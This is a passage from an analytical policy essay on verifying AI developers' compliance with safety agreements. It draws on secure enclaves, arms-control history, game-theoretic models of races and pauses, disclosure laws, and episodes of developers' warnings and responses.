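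Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research worked much like a "rule kept" report, because it gave rivals an upper limit on the speedup but no estimate of it.

### Who sees the details

Letting a trusted third party see everything but publish only a verdict can limit what rivals learn. CSET recommends that a body certified by the US government run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

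But this only helps if both sides trust the inspector, and rival governments may prefer to look at the evidence themselves. Under the full draft of the agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the inspection body would pass all its information unfiltered to both the United States and China. Each country could reach its own conclusion, but each would also hold detailed information about the other's developers. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information as a drawback of their plan. Inspectors are also a risk because they may later work for a competitor. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, which would also give an auditor's knowledge time to go out of date.

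### Checking without looking

Confidential computation replaces much of the inspector's work with a calculation whose inputs stay secret. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Two parties can check that fingerprint, send in their secrets and get back only the answer they agreed on. In the standard example, two millionaires learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Similarly, a developer could send in a model and an evaluator a secret test, and the enclave would output only whether the model's score was above or below 100.

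Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals* what they believe is the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model on another organization's secret questions. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the industry consortium MLCommons' prompts about dangerous subjects. Running the test in a secure enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and reviewing code.

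The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google, which supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's signature. The evaluators knew and accepted that they could not see part of the code. Users of any such system have to believe that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider won't work together against them, and a rival government may not believe this. The pilot also used only a light model on a single H100. The largest models need many linked chips, a case that Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

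Enclaves have other gaps. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that an enclave doesn't by itself stop its software from sending data out, so somebody has to check the software too. Without further protection, whoever keeps the log of results could also show different versions to different readers. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder avoids some of these problems because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust. The developer receives an optical copy of everything sent to the inspector and can confirm that the inspector gets only hashes.

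*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), which analyzes more than 20 kinds of check, uses the term "confidentiality-preserving" for methods that protect corporate and state secrets and personal data. Even a perfect enclave protects only what goes into it, so its answer can still reveal a developer's position in the race. If two developers used an enclave to find out whether they were close, both would learn the answer without seeing each other's scores, and in the two-developer game, knowing that they are close makes them rush.

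### Vague and late reports

Inspectors can also publish less precise results, such as a broad band instead of a score. This helps if the band is wide enough to leave rivals' decisions unchanged. But less precise results are not always safer, since a fairly accurate indicator did slightly more harm than a perfect one in the two-developer game. Vague reports are also harder to act on. If inspectors report only that a developer is "near" a limit, a rival that has promised to respond to violations can't tell whether one has happened.

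Delaying disclosure hides a developer's current position well when models improve quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. This is a drawback for the public, but it partly protects the company. Rivals can still extrapolate. If a developer scored 88 six months ago and has been gaining about 2 points a month, a competitor will guess it is now near 100.

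The more serious objection to delayed reports is that they may come too late to protect a shared pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a lag of a few months can be too long. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by reporting violations at once and everything else later. Other developers would then know quickly that they had to respond, but they would have to act on the inspector's word while waiting for the details, so a false alarm could end a pause that everyone was keeping. Developers would also learn as much from months without an alarm as from a series of "rule kept" reports, including whatever those reports reveal about capability.

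### Equal disclosure

If every developer has to disclose the same things at the same time, the resulting loss is fairer because no developer is the only one without information about its rivals. In the two-developer game at even odds, this helps a developer whose rival already has the information, but both would do better still if neither had it.

The same duty can also harm one developer much more than another. If a company leads because it owns more chips, registering them reveals little, since outsiders can already estimate the number. But a company that leads because of an unusual training method could lose its whole advantage if inspectors examined its training runs and the method leaked.

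## When would rivals accept being monitored?

Developers deciding whether to accept monitoring compare it with what would happen if they refused. The same scheme can therefore be worth accepting for companies that already spy on each other but not for companies that don't.

### What the developers already know

Take the two-developer game again, with a close race as likely as not. Learning the gap costs $c$, and $k$ is each developer's share of the cost of checking an enforceable limit. The payoffs from accepting are the same wherever the developers start, but the payoffs from refusing are not:

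| Situation if they refuse | Payoff now | With free mutual transparency | With an enforceable limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither knows the gap, and both hold back | 6 each | 4 each | $6-k$ each |
| Both pay to watch each other | $4-c$ each | 4 each | $6-k$ each |
| Only one watches | $7.5-c$ for the watcher, 3 for its rival | 4 each | $6-k$ each |

Developers that hold back without watching each other would each lose 2 from transparency without a limit, so they would refuse it. Developers that already watch each other would accept it, because they would get the same information and save $c$. But they would still rush in every close race, so the public would gain nothing.

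When monitoring costs $c$ between 1 and 1.5, each developer may watch only some of the time, and each then gets $6c-3$. Transparency would give each of them 4, so in this range they would accept it if $c$ is below about 1.17 and refuse it if $c$ is higher.

A developer that monitors a rival who can't monitor it back has the most to lose. Its payoff is at least 6 at any monitoring cost up to 1.5, so it would lose at least 2 under transparency, and even a limit would leave it slightly worse off. Its rival would gain 1 from transparency and $3-k$ from the limit.

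Two developers that watch each other should accept the limit whenever $k$ is less than $2+c$. Two developers that don't watch each other already hold back, so today the limit would only add the cost of the checks. They might still sign if they expected spying to become almost free, because refusing would then soon leave them with a payoff of 4 instead of 6. Developers' willingness to join therefore depends partly on how they expect the cost of spying to change.

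In the game, no developer wants to be the first to disclose its capability. A developer that discloses when its rival does not shows the rival how close they are and learns nothing in return, so its payoff falls from 6 to 3. Disclosure doesn't lower its payoff if the rival already knows the gap. Real developers know a lot about each other's released models and chips but much less about unreleased models, so they will probably resist tests of unreleased models more than chip registries, even if no technical secrets could leak.

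### Once everyone knows who is ahead

Developers may also withdraw consent to monitoring when they learn which of them is winning. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and racing carries a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A pact would remove the danger and split the prize equally, but inspections would reduce each developer's payoff by 0.5. If both are equally likely to win, racing is worth 3.5 to each and the pact is worth 4.5, so both sign.

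Now suppose a public test shows that one developer would win 80% of the races that end safely. Racing is then worth 5.6 to the leader and 1.4 to the follower, so the leader refuses a pact that splits the prize equally. An unequal split could still satisfy both, since the leader needs 6.1 of the prize and the follower 1.9, which leaves 2 to bargain over. But they would have to agree on the odds and find a way to divide the prize, for example through licenses, so it is simpler to sign before the test.

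A clear lead also makes the leader's promises harder to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the United States were certain to be the only state to get such AI, it could later gain more by breaking its word than it would lose from any penalty it had accepted beforehand. Its leaders or their aims might also change in the meantime. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would use that advantage. Strong evidence about capability could remove some of this doubt, but it could also reassure rivals who had overestimated the lead.

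### Why arms control is rare

States faced the problem of consenting to monitoring long before AI developers did. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons, although an agreement could give them the same balance of power at less expense. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help an enemy win. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they find this incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

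In their model, one state can secretly build weapons and the other can respond by attacking or building more of its own. They can make a "closed" deal, which relies on spies and satellites, or an "open" deal, in which the arming state cooperates with monitoring. Any deal has to make cheating unattractive. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret program succeeds in one period, $\tau$ the chance that the other side detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded, and $a$ the cost of running it. Let $S$ be the total value that the deal saves and $G$ what the cheater gains from new weapons compared with being punished. Leaving out discounting, a closed deal is possible when

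$$[\lambda+(1-\lambda)\tau]\,S\;\ge\;\lambda G-a .$$

The left side is the largest reward the cheater can lose times the chance of losing it, and the right side is the net temptation to cheat. With $\lambda=0.2$, $S=3$, $G=10$ and $a=0.5$, the rival has to detect at least 37.5% of programs in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. A faster or more powerful weapon raises it.

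If spying can't reach that level, inspectors have to make up the difference, but the watching state must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or arming itself than by keeping the deal. With the other numbers unchanged, if the inspected state is safe as long as detection stays below 50%, any level between 37.5% and 50% works. If it is safe only below 25%, no level works, and the two states arm even though both would prefer a deal.

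The model also implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. With perfect monitoring, a cheater and its rival would end up where they would have been without a deal, and in the meantime the deal saves both money. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and inspect.

### Battleships, palaces and missiles

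Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could count them without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes. Inspectors could have told the difference, as Allied supervisors had done in Germany, but Britain feared they would also discover how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

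The monitoring side can misread a rival's resistance if it doesn't understand what the rival fears, as happened in Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programs. But that office also protected Saddam, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed the inspections that threatened the regime, and American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

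In the Cold War, better satellites made some inspections unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman argue this is why the SALT I talks succeeded after similar negotiations in 1964 had failed. But satellites couldn't reliably follow the smaller, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty later banned. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The final treaty allowed inspectors at only one production site. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

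A large data center is slow to build and easy to see, but the code and data for a forbidden training run may sit beside a company's most valuable legitimate work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes a related dilemma for any technology with civilian uses, where states want to curb military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small, and the same may be true of a developer that depends on a single secret.

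### How far the explanation reaches

The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that fear of exposure caused 40% of the failures to control arms. Coe and Vaynman also judge how severe the fear was mostly from what officials said, and officials can have other reasons to keep inspectors out. In the INF case, Soviet political leaders eventually concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. AI companies that cite confidentiality may likewise be trying to avoid embarrassment.

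Other scholars think the main obstacle is political. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider essential, and that Washington tends to overlook their violations to keep the arms control process going. If so, better monitoring would achieve little, because Washington would often ignore what it found. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) holds that governments use agreements to disarm, to stabilize a rivalry and to gain an advantage, often all at once, and uses the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as its example. A state seeking an advantage might reject a deal even if it could be verified safely.

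Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so ambition alone doesn't explain why no deal exists. They also think domestic hawks can block agreements mainly because safe inspections aren't thorough enough to satisfy them. Neither reply helps much if governments disagree about who would win an arms race, because each may then expect to gain more from racing than from any deal. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that political uncertainty, from events such as leadership changes or social unrest, can make arms control possible and helps explain why some agreements include intrusive verification and others very little.

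### What a refusal reveals

American officials inferred guilt from Iraq's refusal, and that kind of inference is often sound. Suppose a regulator restricts each developer in proportion to how dangerous it thinks the developer's models are, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely at the start. Each developer can prove its own level. If nobody does, the regulator assumes 50 for each, so every developer below 50 gains by disclosing. The regulator then knows that the silent ones average 75, so those below 75 disclose too. This continues until only the most dangerous developer has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this process unraveling, and it suggests that a voluntary scheme could work almost as well as a compulsory one.

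Unraveling stops early if disclosure itself harms developers. Suppose rivals learn from what a developer discloses, and this hurts the developer as much as being assumed $d$ points more dangerous. Developers then disclose only if their danger level is below $100-2d$. At $d=10$, a fifth of developers stay silent and their average danger is 90, so silence is a bad sign. At $d=30$, three fifths stay silent and their average is 70. At $d=50$, nobody discloses, so silence is not evidence of danger. A regulator that ignores this harm will be too suspicious of developers that have valuable secrets.

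The argument also requires that a developer has evidence to show, that others know it does, and that everyone agrees which results are good. A high capability score may attract customers and alarm regulators, so a developer that withholds its score could be hiding either a high score or a low one.

Inspections are also limited because they can verify weapons but not intentions. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may have advanced weapons and a big one that may attack it. The small country is probably normal but could be "crazy", in which case it might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists. If it is unarmed, it keeps inspectors out so that the big country won't see it as an easy target. If it is armed, it may also keep them out, because the big country could take open possession of weapons as a sign that it is crazy.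 When it would refuse inspections either way, the big country can't tell from a refusal whether it is armed.

### When doubt replaces weapons

Baliga and Sjöström use this model to show that ambiguity can reduce arming. The following numbers are invented but satisfy their conditions. The small country loses 10 if attacked while unarmed and 6 if attacked while armed. Arming costs 2 and always works. There is a 40% chance that the big country never attacks, a 30% chance that it always attacks, and a 30% chance that it is an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small country is probably unarmed.

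With full disclosure, an unarmed small country faces an attack 60% of the time and expects to lose 6. Arming deters opportunists and cuts its expected loss to $0.3\times6+2=3.8$, so it arms. When nobody can see whether it is armed, arming doesn't change the chance of an attack. It still reduces the damage from an attack by 4, but that is worth the cost of 2 only if an attack is more likely than not. In equilibrium, the small country arms some of the time and the big country attacks half the time.

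Every type of big country prefers this ambiguity, because it faces fewer new weapons. The small country is worse off, since it expects to lose 5 instead of 3.8. With other numbers, both countries can gain from ambiguity. But the big country has no reason to tolerate any doubt if arming is so expensive that a normal small country wouldn't arm even with full disclosure. If arming is cheap, ambiguity does little to prevent it, and opportunists would rather know.

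In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) reach a more favorable conclusion about information. They model a country that may build a bomb and an enemy whose intelligence system is right with probability $\alpha$, which both countries know. The first country can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but this may leave it worse off than an attack would. They prove that a more accurate system never lowers either country's expected payoff in equilibrium.

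In the paper's numerical example, the quality of the enemy's intelligence, $\alpha$, is 0.8, and the enemy attacks 73% of the time. It attacks 37.5% of the time even when the first country has no bomb, refuses inspection, and is correctly reported to have no bomb. The enemy knows that weak intelligence tempts the first country to build, so it doesn't trust a reassuring report. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.95, the paper's formulas give an overall chance of attack of about 9%. The enemy's payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.94, and the payoff of a country that would never open its facilities rises from 0.125 to 0.148. Better intelligence also makes inspections less necessary, so a country that would have opened its facilities at 0.8 refuses at 0.95.

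According to Ma and Biran (2023), the watched country no longer necessarily gains from more accurate intelligence if only the watching country knows how accurate it is. Both sides therefore have to know, which is a reason to publish the error rates of any agreed monitoring system.

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because different findings prompt an attack. In the model of Jelnov and colleagues, the watching country wants to attack if its rival has a bomb, so accurate information protects a rival that has none. The same information would endanger that rival in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where an opportunist wants to attack if the other side is unarmed. An AI developer should therefore be more willing to prove that it has paused if its rivals would respond by pausing too than if they would use the time to pull ahead.

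### A pause with costly monitoring

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this choice for two countries considering a joint pause in AI development. If either refuses, both race. Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. One country starts six months behind the other but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

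Monitoring finds a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ times a month. If the other side has $w$ months to respond before it loses its position, the chance of a finding in time is $1-e^{-mw}$. A country that the monitors catch ends up in a race and gets 1.0, so cheating doesn't pay if

$$m\ge\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

At the start, with $w=12$, monitors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and pausing instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept an $m$ above $1.5/27\approx0.056$. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least 6.89 months.

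The response time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. A secret program that starts in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts in month 24 needs only 5.7. The agreement therefore stops being worth its cost in month 18.9, although neither country has cheated and the gap in capability hasn't changed. The result depends heavily on the price of monitoring:

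| Cost of monitoring | Shortest response time that supports a deal | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half the base cost | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Base cost | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Twice the base cost | 13.79 months | Never |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. At the base cost, a two-month delay in restarting development means the deal lasts only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the countries also agree to do the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the deal lasts until month 25.5.

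Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could never start a pause at the base cost, though they could at half that cost. If the stakes are unequal, and the leader would get 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from pausing and the deal ends in month 10.8.

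These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and assumed that monitors never raise a false alarm. The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan uses the much higher disaster risks from the scenario behind the model, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. A deal then becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research and ends in month 10.4.

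### Money and secrets

Gan finds that cheaper monitoring extends cooperation, whereas Coe and Vaynman argue that more monitoring can prevent it. Both can be right because they consider different drawbacks of monitoring. Gan includes only the resources it requires, such as staff and equipment, and not any harm from what the monitors reveal. Coe and Vaynman include only that harm and leave out the budget, which they consider negligible next to the costs of arming and war.

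Gan's formulas can account for both the cost of monitoring and what it reveals. Suppose a new kind of inspection halves the cost but also teaches each country so much about the other that breaking the agreement becomes more profitable. If the payoff from a successful secret advance rises from 3.2 to about 4.2, the deal ends in month 18.9, just as it would with the more expensive inspections. If the payoff rises to 5, the deal ends earlier, around month 11. Cheaper monitoring therefore helps if it saves labor or equipment, but may not help if it is cheaper because inspectors can look at everything.

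Whether countries accept monitoring also depends on what they would get without a deal. In Gan's model, a country that refuses gets 1.0. Suppose instead that refusal left both countries in an informal truce worth 2 to each, while a country caught cheating on a deal still faced a race. Each would then gain only 0.5 from signing, and at the base cost they would refuse from the start. At half the cost, a deal would last until just before month 6. Like the developers that hold back in ignorance, countries with a tolerable truce have little reason to sign a formal agreement unless they expect the truce to fail.

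Coe and Vaynman expect better satellites and other sensors to make arms control easier. This is compatible with the loss from cheaper spying in the two-developer game, because their sensors check conduct under an agreed limit, while the developers have no limit and spy to learn about capability. The same satellite could serve both purposes, so if it became available before any limit existed, it could start a race that an agreement would have prevented.

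For AI checks that already exist, secrecy is probably a larger obstacle than expense. Location checks on chips, for example, would cost very little compared with what leading developers spend on compute. Nobody knows yet what the most informative checks would cost. A developer can also withdraw consent for reasons unrelated to secrecy or expense. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

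## How have developers responded to disclosure duties and safety warnings?

AI developers have mostly accepted existing disclosure duties, and some have asked for more. This may be partly because current rules send the most sensitive information to officials, not competitors. Rivals do see public warnings about a dangerous model, however, and may respond by speeding up their own work.

### What developers have to disclose

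California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

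Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act has similar publication duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

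The European Union's AI Act relies more on officials. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission about them, assess their risks, report serious incidents and hand over technical documentation on request. The public gets a summary of the training data. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

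The US federal government has no comparable law. An executive order from early June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release.

| What a developer discloses | Who receives it | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Everyone | The developer's risk thresholds and planned precautions |
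| Report on a new model (California, New York) | Everyone, after redactions | More about a model it can usually test for itself |
| Risks from internal models (California) | State officials | Nothing directly |
| Safety incidents (California, New York, EU) | Officials | Nothing, unless someone publishes the incident |
| Technical documentation (EU) | The Commission, on request | Nothing directly |
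| Access before release (US, voluntary) | The federal government | Nothing directly |

These rules do little to help developers monitor one another, because the information they make public is mostly about released models. Information about internal capabilities, which rivals would most like to know about, stays with officials unless it leaks.

### What developers said about the rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that the law also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage independent evaluators. Such reports could reveal more to rivals than the disclosures current law requires, as Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report did even after redaction.

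OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. It would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI may want this because it supports the duties, because one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state rules, or both. By July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was saying that everyone at the frontier agreed on third-party testing (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

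Some developers objected to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Google signed it in July 2025, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. He also complained about copyright rules and slow approvals. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Google's objections partly fit the theory that developers resist monitoring because of what rivals might learn. Meta's stated reasons don't concern rivals, and its refusal isn't evidence that it secretly fears them.

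### Why a developer might not warn

Ding's model concerns voluntary warnings. A developer tests its models and sometimes finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, for instance by patching their software. But such findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can also take the warning as a sign that the developer has made progress. The rival may then bring forward its next training run.

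In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of projects produce evidence of danger, and 70% of those are advanced, meaning that the developer has a lead its rival could still overcome. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival. The rival gains from speeding up after a warning only if it thinks the developer is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced developer has a more valuable lead to protect. Publishing a warning is worth $b$ to either, and preparing one costs $k$, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival responds to a fraction $x$ of warnings by speeding up, a developer with evidence warns when

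$$k \le b-Kx,$$

where $K$ is 3 for an advanced developer and 1 for the other kind. Advanced developers therefore withhold more warnings whenever there is any chance of a response.

If $b$ were 4 and the rival never sped up in response to a warning, a third of developers of each kind would warn. A developer that warned would then have a 70% chance of being advanced, and the rival would want to speed up. But if the rival always sped up after a warning, only 8% of advanced developers would warn, compared with 25% of the others. A developer that warned would then have only a 44% chance of being advanced, and the rival wouldn't benefit from speeding up.

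In equilibrium, the rival believes every warning about the danger but still speeds up after 61% of them. That response leads 18% of advanced developers and 28% of the others to warn, and a developer that warns has exactly a 60% chance of being advanced.

### Paying for warnings

A government could encourage more warnings by rewarding them. In Ding's example, a warning reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival that speeds up increases it by 4. Without any warnings, the overall risk is 3.6%. The following results come from Ding's formulas:

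| Outside reward for a warning | Advanced developers that warn | Others that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.02 |
| 1.7 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.04 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.08 |

A small reward makes everyone slightly safer, while a large one does harm. The reward brings in more warnings, including more from advanced developers, but the rival also speeds up in response to a larger share of them. Once the rival responds to more than three quarters of the warnings, its extra speed adds more danger than the warnings remove.

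A regulator who checked only who was warning, and whether the warnings were accurate, would see no sign of a faster race, because the chance that a warning comes from an advanced developer is 60% in each of the first three rows. It stays at exactly 60% only if the rival has a single, known threshold. If rivals differ in how costly it is for them to speed up, Ding finds that the percentage rises a little with the reward, but by less than it would if rivals didn't react.

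The first row is an example of a more general result. If a developer's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt the developer, voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk. Preparing a warning takes resources and may reduce the developer's lead. The developer will warn only if it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster rival, so its decision to warn is evidence that the warning helps.

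A developer might publish a warning that increases the risk if the warning also brings it publicity, customers or legal protection. The result may also not hold if the warning mainly protects the developer's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

Unrewarded warnings don't lower either developer's payoff in this example. The developer that warns could have stayed silent, so warning doesn't leave it worse off. Its rival is indifferent between the two speeds, so it gains nothing on average by speeding up, but it benefits from the protection against accidents. Voluntary disclosure therefore avoids the loss that free information causes in the two-developer game, but it produces very few warnings.

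### Publishing a danger or reporting it to officials

A legal duty to disclose changes this because developers can no longer choose which findings to withhold. If every developer in Ding's example had to publish its evidence, a warning would mean a 70% chance that the developer was advanced, and the rival would always speed up. The risk of an accident would rise from 3.6% to 3.8%. For an advanced developer with no outside reward, the payoff would be 2.25 lower than if it had stayed silent, even before the cost of preparing the report, while its rival would be better off.

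If the duty were to report only to officials, who can arrange the same protection without alerting the rival, the risk would fall to 3.0%. Even if secrecy made the protection a third less effective, the risk would be 3.2%, still lower than under a duty to publish. With other numbers, publishing could be the better option. If a warning removed more danger than a faster rival added, publishing everything would also lower the risk, and it might reach people that a confidential report would not.

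Ding also considers adding an optional confidential channel alongside public warnings. Suppose the outside reward is 3.25, a confidential report is worth 3.75 to a developer, and a public one is worth 4. An advanced developer gives up only 0.25 by staying confidential, so it warns publicly only if it expects to lose no more than that from the rival's response. The rival therefore speeds up after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. With the confidential channel, about 31% of advanced developers and 33% of the others report their findings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel.

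California's confidential reports on internal models resemble this channel, but in Ding's model the benefit comes from what defenders do with the information. The reports would therefore protect nobody if the state office filed a summary and couldn't get anyone to act on it.

### When rivals doubt the warning

In Ding's model, a rival can verify the danger and is unsure only about the developer's progress. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines rivals that doubt the danger itself. Two developers each have a private system for detecting risks, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

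In this model, developers wait until the risk is too high before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. If a developer discloses selectively to make a danger look worse, its rivals trust shared evidence less. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

The two models support different kinds of disclosure. If rivals believe a warning but use it to judge the developer's progress, a confidential channel helps. If they suspect exaggeration, they need to see more evidence, which may reveal progress the developer wants to hide. An evaluator trusted by both sides could check the evidence and confirm the danger without sharing the other details, although rivals might still infer something from the confirmation.

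Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview partly fits both models. As Ding recounts, Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that the unreleased AI model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. OpenAI also expanded a program, running since February, that gives approved users access to its cybersecurity tools.

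Altman's remark fits what the ICML model predicts, but he may have sincerely thought the danger exaggerated, and a competitor has reason to belittle a rival's product in any case. Philstar (2026) reports similar criticism in June from others in the industry and from White House officials, who said that Anthropic overstated the risks and was using safety to slow its rivals. The White House still acknowledged how powerful Mythos was, so some of the critics accepted the evidence of its capability but disputed Anthropic's conclusions from it.

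The episode is weaker evidence for Ding's model. The public record doesn't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule, and OpenAI may have expanded its program to help defenders. Anthropic also published a summary of its AI model's benchmark results, so OpenAI didn't have to infer that model's capability from the warning. The announcement also brought Anthropic publicity, so the guarantee that unrewarded warnings reduce the risk doesn't apply to it.

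Neither model includes government reactions, which could make developers more reluctant to warn. According to Axios, fears about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to intervene twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios's account doesn't show that Anthropic's warning caused the first intervention. But a developer that expects officials to restrict its product after a warning has another reason to stay silent, especially if the product is ahead of its rivals'.

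### A rumor about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it responded to news of a rival's progress. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company writes that on September 1 it heard rumors that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. "Inspired by these rumors" and by the performance of a new internal model, it set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The problem in the paper's title is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down.

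OpenAI's agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumor, about work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, was exaggerated. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes, but when it contacted them after finishing its own proof, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI had sped up in response to a breakthrough its rivals hadn't made, much as the United States built missiles in response to exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

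The episode is good evidence that even inaccurate news of a rival's progress can lead a developer to start new work within days. It is less clear how much the rumor mattered. OpenAI also cites its new model as a reason, and it had been training that model since August 28, before it heard the rumor. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster also said OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) repeats the September 1 start date, but attributes it to OpenAI.

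The case also does not show that such news makes developers less careful. The rumor was about mathematics, not a dangerous capability, and OpenAI responded by running a model it had already built. OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards throughout. A developer that shortened its safety tests to catch up would be much closer to what the race models describe.

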